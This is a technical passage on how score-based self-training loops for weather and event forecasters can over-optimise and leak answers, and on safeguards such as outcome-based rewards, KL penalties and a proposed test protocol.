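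Combining CSI with a physical score might not help a forecasting loop, because both could give high marks to the same kind of storm. But an observation-based score already works like a set of preferences, because each day it rewards forecasts that put the storm over the town it hit. Here w is the true probability of a storm over A, so a calibrated ensemble should produce exactly a mixture with shares w and 1 − w.

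With a limited number of candidates, though, rare storms can still disappear. Suppose a generative model puts the storm over A in a share p of its candidates, and the score always picks a candidate with the storm in the right place if there is one. After the model retrains on the winners alone, the new share is

p′ = w[1 − (1 − p)ᴷ] + (1 − w)pᴷ

When p is small, this is roughly wKp, which is smaller than p if w is less than 1/K. With ten candidates, the model's forecast for a storm with a true probability of 30% settles at 29%. For a storm with a true probability of 5%, the forecast falls from 5% to 2.0%, then 0.9%, then 0.4% over three rounds of retraining. In the first round, on 60% of the days when the rarer storm hits A, none of the ten candidates contains it, so the model trains on a storm over B instead.

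In this example, the rare storm disappears from the ensemble even though the score contains no errors. If observations make up half the training data in every round, the storm's forecast probability settles at 3.2%. That is still too low, but the storm stays in the ensemble.

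## Limiting and detecting over-optimisation

The most direct safeguard against a flawed score is to use actual outcomes to select which generated forecasts the model learns from. Researchers have tested this mainly on language models that forecast events such as elections and court rulings.

### Training on resolved questions

The simplest design is close to BeamVQ's. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues had a language model answer each question several times, reasoning to a probability each time. Once they knew the outcomes, they kept the answers with good Brier scores and fine-tuned the model on them. They also proposed repeating this with the fine-tuned model until the training questions ran out, which would make the process a loop.

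Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, trained models on their worse forecasts as well as their better ones. They had a language model make two different forecasts for each of 9,427 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, then used DPO to train it to prefer the forecast closer to the outcome. On 2,300 later questions, the average Brier score improved from 0.221 to 0.200 (9.5%) for Phi-4 and from 0.212 to 0.197 (7.1%) for a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

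The training texts also contained news summaries, so the models might have improved just by learning recent facts. To check this, the researchers trained copies on pairs in which they picked the preferred forecast at random. The Phi-4 copy reached 0.214, so about a third of Phi-4's gain didn't depend on the outcomes. The DeepSeek copy didn't improve at all. The BeamVQ ablation lacks the equivalent control of training on a randomly chosen candidate instead of the highest-scoring one.

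*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes Foresight Learning, a reinforcement learning method that uses outcomes to reward forecasts. For each of 5,120 events, the model reads only news from before a cutoff date and makes four forecasts. A separate, frozen language model then reads later news to establish what happened. Each forecast's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which is a proper score. Training makes forecasts with above-average rewards more probable.

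On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, this reduced the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.218 to 0.104. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model gave a Brier score of 0.239, so averaging out noise explains little of the gain. The untrained model was a weak starting point, though, because always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

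### How outcome-based training can still cause overconfidence

A proper score rewards honest probabilities only if training preserves the size of the differences between scores. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and a model produces two forecasts, 90% and 100%. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0 if the event happens, and 0.81 and 1 if it doesn't. The 90% forecast has the lower expected error, at 0.09 compared with 0.10. But the 100% forecast scores better nine times out of ten, so a method that records only which forecast scored better will favour it.

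The preference pairs have this weakness. After training, the share of the DeepSeek model's forecasts with a Brier score below 0.05 rose from 23% to 33%, while the share above 0.5 rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. The forecasts had become more extreme, which usually improved accuracy but also led to a few more large errors.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found a stronger version of the problem in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, with the negative Brier score as the reward. They first used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several forecasts for the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. With two forecasts, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, so a large error is penalised no more than a small one. Of the resulting forecasts, 39.3%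 were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1.

Without the division, the figure fell to 7.9%. But this model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote incomplete sentences, so the researchers added penalties for gibberish and missing explanations. Their best system used a related method, 100,000 extra questions and the combined forecasts of seven runs. Its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market prices.

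Selecting the highest-scoring forecasts causes a similar problem in models that imitate their training data. If an event has a 70% chance and the candidate forecasts range from 0% to 100%, the highest-scoring forecast is 100% in the 70% of cases where the event happens and 0% in the rest. A network trained on these forecasts with squared error would learn their average, 70%, but a language model trained to reproduce the winning texts would learn to forecast 100% most of the time.

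Rewarding only correct answers is riskier still, because the reward does not depend on whether the model's stated uncertainty is accurate. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that this can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves, and describes a method that adds a Brier term to the reward.

### Leaked answers

An outcome is a fair test only if the model had no access to it when making the forecast. Rather than waiting for events to happen, researchers usually backtest, asking the model about past events as if they were still in the future. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answer can leak to the model.

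The choice of question can reveal the answer. If researchers in 2025 include only questions that already have an answer, and ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset concern events that resolved early, so they require no real forecasting. Search engines can also leak answers. A search for "wuhan", restricted to pages from before December 2018, gave prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

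Training can also leak answers, because one answer can reveal another. A model that has learned who won an election can work out who won the primary. In the Polymarket experiments with Brier rewards, Turtel and colleagues therefore used each question once, in order of date. They warn that repeated passes lead to severe overfitting. They also made sure every test forecast came after the last training question had resolved. *Future-as-Label* instead divides the data by forecast date, so a training question from 30 January could have resolved after the first test forecasts on 1 February. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) avoided live search by taking both its questions and its evidence from a fixed news archive.

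A common check for leaks compares a model's scores on events from before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on events from after their training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised any answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on questions about the earlier events. Models have more relevant information about the period close to the end of their training data, which can produce the same gap in scores as a leak.

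Even a partial leak can have a large effect. Suppose it moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times as large, so the squared error falls by a share of

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

Moving halfway to the truth removes 75% of the squared error, and moving 30% of the way removes 51%.

The same formula is also relevant to whether BeamVQ's beam search used the true outcomes during testing. SimVP-v2's squared error on storms fell by half, and moving each forecast only 29% of the way towards the true outcome would be enough to produce that. This isn't evidence of a leak. Researchers could test for one by replacing the test outcomes with those of other days and running the search again. If the forecasts change, the search has access to the outcomes.

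### Slow and missing outcomes

Training on events that haven't happened yet avoids most of these leaks, but it takes time. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with questions about the next day. Every evening, three small language models searched the web and forecast 500 events. The following evening, a program looked up the outcomes, calculated Brier rewards and updated the models. Over eight days, their accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved.

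On average, the program found no outcome for 35.65% of the questions at the scheduled time and discarded them. If events that are postponed or poorly reported differ from the rest, the models learn from an unrepresentative sample. The models could also look up betting odds, so some of the improvement might come from copying the market more closely.

For questions that take months to resolve, market prices can replace outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats them as the best available approximation of the true probabilities. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between variance and bias. If an event has a 70% chance, a single outcome of 0 or 1 has a root-mean-square error of 0.46 as an estimate of that probability, compared with 0.05 for a price that is five percentage points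 too high. But the errors in outcomes average out, so with more than about 84 similar events, their average becomes the better guide.

Rain forecasters rarely face this delay, so they can easily score predictions against real outcomes during training. Severe storms are the main exception, because many years can pass between two in the same place.

### Correcting pseudo-labels with observations

Some inputs have no recorded outcome, for example because a radar failed. Two related methods use pseudo-labels for these inputs and correct them using cases with known outcomes.

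Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the first, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It estimates quantities such as an average. With N pseudo-labels f(x̃ᵢ) and n other cases that have both a pseudo-label f(xⱼ) and an observation yⱼ, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

The first term is the average pseudo-label. The second corrects it by the average error on the observed cases.

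Suppose a forecaster has pseudo-labels for 1,000 storms with no rainfall observations, and they average 12 mm. For another 100 storms, the pseudo-labels average 11 mm and the observations average 9 mm. The pseudo-labels for these 100 storms are 2 mm too high on average, so the corrected estimate of mean rainfall for the 1,000 storms is 10 mm.

The corrected estimate is more precise than the average of the 100 observations alone. If rainfall varies between storms with a standard deviation of 10 mm, that average has a standard error of 1 mm. If the pseudo-labels have a standard deviation of 8 mm and their errors have a standard deviation of 6 mm, the corrected estimate has a standard error of √(8²/1000 + 6²/100), or 0.65 mm. It would take observations of about 236 storms to reach the same precision without pseudo-labels.

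Banghua Zhu and colleagues applied the same idea to training in *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023). If ℓ is the loss and ỹ is a pseudo-label, the total loss is

L = mean of ℓ(x, ỹ) over all inputs − mean of ℓ(x, ỹ) over observed cases + mean of ℓ(x, y) over observed cases

If the pseudo-labels are accurate, the last two terms nearly cancel and the model learns from all the inputs. If they are poor, the first two terms still cancel on average, which leaves ordinary training on observations.

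Both methods require the observed cases to be representative. Suppose the 100 observed storms are all moderate. The pseudo-labels are 2 mm too high for moderate storms but 10 mm too low for severe ones, which make up 10% of the 1,000. The right correction is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8 mm, so the estimate should be 11.2 mm, not 10 mm. Rain gauges that break in violent storms could cause this kind of error. Giving more weight to storm types that are less likely to be recorded can fix it, but only if every type has some records.

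A training loop also has to generate and select pseudo-labels in the same way for observed and unobserved cases. If it uses the observed outcome to select a prediction, the pseudo-labels will be more accurate for the observed cases than for the others, and the correction will be too small. The model that generates the pseudo-labels also shouldn't have trained on the cases used to measure its errors.

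In BeamVQ and SFP, every input with a pseudo-label also has a known outcome. "All inputs" and "observed cases" are the same set, so the first two terms cancel exactly, leaving only ordinary training on observations. Doubly robust self-training therefore can't improve these loops unless researchers add inputs without known outcomes.

The correction would still be useful as a warning. Before each training round, researchers could average the difference between the pseudo-labels and the observations for each of several types of weather. If the labels for one type are 5 mm/h too high on average, the model will learn that error in the next round. Researchers should define the types by the input rather than by the rain that followed, because grouping by outcome would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

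### Limiting how far the model moves

When the score can't be made reliable, researchers can limit its influence. A common way is to subtract a penalty for the KL divergence from the original model π₀, so that training maximises

E[S] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the new model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each forecast y by a factor that grows with its score:

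π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(S(y)/β)

If the original scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the new scores have a mean of 1/β and the same standard deviation.

For the same gain in average score, the penalised solution changes the distribution of predictions less than keeping only the highest-scoring candidate does. Best-of-ten selection raises the average score by 1.54 at a KL divergence of 1.40 and narrows the spread of scores. The penalised solution reaches the same average at a divergence of 1.54²/2 = 1.18 and keeps the full spread. A training loop could approximate it by generating many candidates and drawing the label at random, with each candidate's probability proportional to e^(S/β).

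The penalty limits how far the model moves in total only if the reference model π₀ stays fixed. In the earlier example of an error that grows with the score, quality is s − s²/4 at an average score of s. With β = 1 and a fixed π₀, the average score settles at 1 and quality stays at 0.75, however long training lasts. If we instead measure the divergence from the latest model in each round, the average score rises by 1 every round, and quality over five rounds is 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0 and −1.25. In the Polymarket experiments with Brier rewards, Turtel and colleagues reset the reference model regularly, so their penalty limited how far the model moved between resets, but not in total.

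A KL penalty also discourages harmful and useful changes alike. Gao and colleagues found that in their language-model experiments the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Choosing β is easier if the score has a clear meaning. If S is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast is good, then by Bayes' rule β = 1 gives the original model's distribution conditional on the forecast being good. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues for rewards with such a meaning, so that about 80% of the answers with a reward of 0.8 are correct, even as the model changes. CSI isn't a probability of this kind, so researchers would have to find β by experiment.

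BeamVQ and SFP train models to make point forecasts, which have no probabilities to penalise. The closest equivalent is to add a loss term for the squared distance between the new forecast and the original model's forecast. In the storm example, the label is (1, 9) and the original forecast is (5, 5), so weighting them equally leads to (3, 7). The 2024 version of BeamVQ pairs the same label with the observation, which leads to (5.5, 4.5). The observation is therefore a better anchor when one is available.

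*Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cazaux, Rudd and colleagues, 2026) describes two other limits for models that forecast share returns. Clipping removes the incentive to change a forecast's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. Freezing the pretrained layers at the start of fine-tuning protects what they have learned while the new parts of the network adjust.

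They also keep the reward between −1 and 1 by setting it to 2e^(−MSE) − 1, which can encourage gambling. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be −2 or 2. A forecast of 0 always has a squared error of 4 and a reward of −0.96. A forecast of 2 has a reward of 1 half the time and almost −1 otherwise, for an average of about 0. The reward therefore favours betting on one outcome, although 0 has the lowest expected squared error. This should hardly matter for daily share returns in their ordinary units, because their squared errors are far below 1, but it could matter for rainfall.

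### Side effects in WeatherCraft

WeatherCraft combines several of these limits. Li and colleagues penalised divergence from the fixed, pretrained model, clipped the updates and stopped training after 100 updates. They trained separate versions for land and ocean extremes, using two methods for each. The ordinary method generates eight independent forecasts for each starting date. The branching method generates forecasts that share their first days and then split, which makes it easier to tell which later developments raised the reward.

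Their results include several measures that weren't part of the reward. In this table, the rewarded measures are the first row for land and the first for the ocean:

| Measure | Before | Ordinary method | Branching method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land: CSI for lasting temperature extremes | 0.1767 | 0.1791 | 0.1822 |
| Land: temperature error (K) | 3.3437 | 3.3592 | 3.3863 |
| Land: error over all weather variables | 0.6027 | 0.6064 | 0.6088 |
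| Ocean: CSI for the warmest 10% of days | 0.5561 | 0.5576 | 0.5598 |
| Ocean: CSI for the warmest 5% of days | 0.4730 | 0.4749 | 0.4776 |
| Ocean: sea surface temperature error (°C) | 0.3849 | 0.3848 | 0.3864 |
| Ocean: error over all weather variables | 0.5029 | 0.5054 | 0.5088 |

CSI also rose for rarer ocean extremes, so the model didn't just learn to cross the rewarded threshold. But seven of the eight changes in error were increases, and the branching method, which raised CSI more, also raised the errors more. On land, it raised CSI by 3.1% and temperature error by 1.3%. The increases in error are small, and someone who mainly needs warnings of extremes might accept them, but they are the clearest published sign that rewarding CSI can make a weather model less accurate in other ways.

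Over-forecasting may be the cause, because it can raise a CSI as low as the one for land while also increasing squared error. A wider spread between ensemble members could also be the cause, because Li and colleagues calculated these errors for individual members. The results for the CSI-trained versions don't include frequency bias or ensemble spread, which would help to distinguish between the two explanations. They also don't include a version without the KL penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

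The version trained on CRPS had no such trade-off between its reward and squared error. It was trained only on one- and two-day forecasts, yet CRPS at 15 days improved from 0.2476 to 0.2421, and the error of the ensemble average fell from 0.5967 to 0.5906. This is less surprising because CRPS is more closely related to squared error than CSI is, but it still suggests that a proper score is the safer reward when general accuracy matters.

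Li and colleagues chose which version to keep by measuring CSI after every eighth update on 16 dates separate from the training dates. For the ordinary method on land, the best version came after 24 updates. For the branching method, the last version was best on both tasks. This rule can detect overfitting to the training dates, but it can't detect over-optimisation, because CSI is also the score being rewarded. With the branching method, the rule selected the final version even though the other errors had increased.

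### A test protocol for the loop

No published experiment on a forecasting loop appears to combine all the checks needed to detect over-optimisation. The following protocol combines methods from the studies above and earlier ones. It is not an established standard, and its dates and numerical limits are only examples.

1. **Divide the data by date.** Train the simulator and the forecasting model on 2010 to 2019, use 2020 and 2021 to decide when to stop, and keep 2022 and 2023 for a single final test. Leave a gap of a few weeks between periods, because weather conditions can persist.
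2. **Check for leaks.** Run the test forecasts once with the real outcomes on file and once with shuffled outcomes. The forecasts should be identical.
3. **Choose the held-out scores in advance.** The loop must never use them for selection. At least one should differ in kind from the reward, because WeatherCraft's results at a second threshold didn't reveal the rise in its errors. If the reward is CSI, suitable choices are CRPS, squared error and the energy spectrum, for ordinary weather as well as storms.
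4. **Measure every round.** Plot the reward, the held-out scores, frequency bias at each threshold, ensemble spread and calibration. In a calibrated ensemble, the spread of the members roughly matches the typical error of their average. For a point forecast, the spread of the candidates can at least show whether they are becoming more alike.
5. **Run two controls.** One trains on observations alone for the same number of steps. The other trains on randomly chosen candidates, which separates the effect of selection from the effect of extra generated data.
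6. **Fix the stopping rule before training.** For example, stop when CRPS has worsened for two rounds in a row, or when the frequency bias for heavy rain is 0.2 further from 1 than it was at the start. Then return to the last round before the problem began.
7. **Continue one run past that point.** This shows whether the rule stopped training too early or too late.

The final test should cover more than one season. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who assumes one election result and bases every other forecast on it has an even chance of an excellent score. Similarly, an unusually wet summer could inflate the score of a model that over-forecasts rain. Because neighbouring days are similar, researchers can calculate confidence intervals by resampling blocks of 30 days instead of single days, as Li and colleagues did.

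The plots would help to distinguish between different problems:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The reward rises on training dates but falls on later ones | Overfitting to the training dates |
| The reward and frequency bias both rise while CRPS worsens | The score rewards over-forecasting |
| The reward rises while spread shrinks faster than error | Repeated selection is making the ensemble overconfident |
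| The observation-only control improves as much as the loop | The gain comes from longer training |
| The random-candidate control improves as much as the loop | The generated data helps, but the score adds nothing |

This would be feasible for the models in the SFP paper. ConvLSTM took 12 hours to train on storms with SFP, so running the loop and each of the two controls five times would take at most about 180 hours on the same hardware, plus time for extra rounds and measurements.
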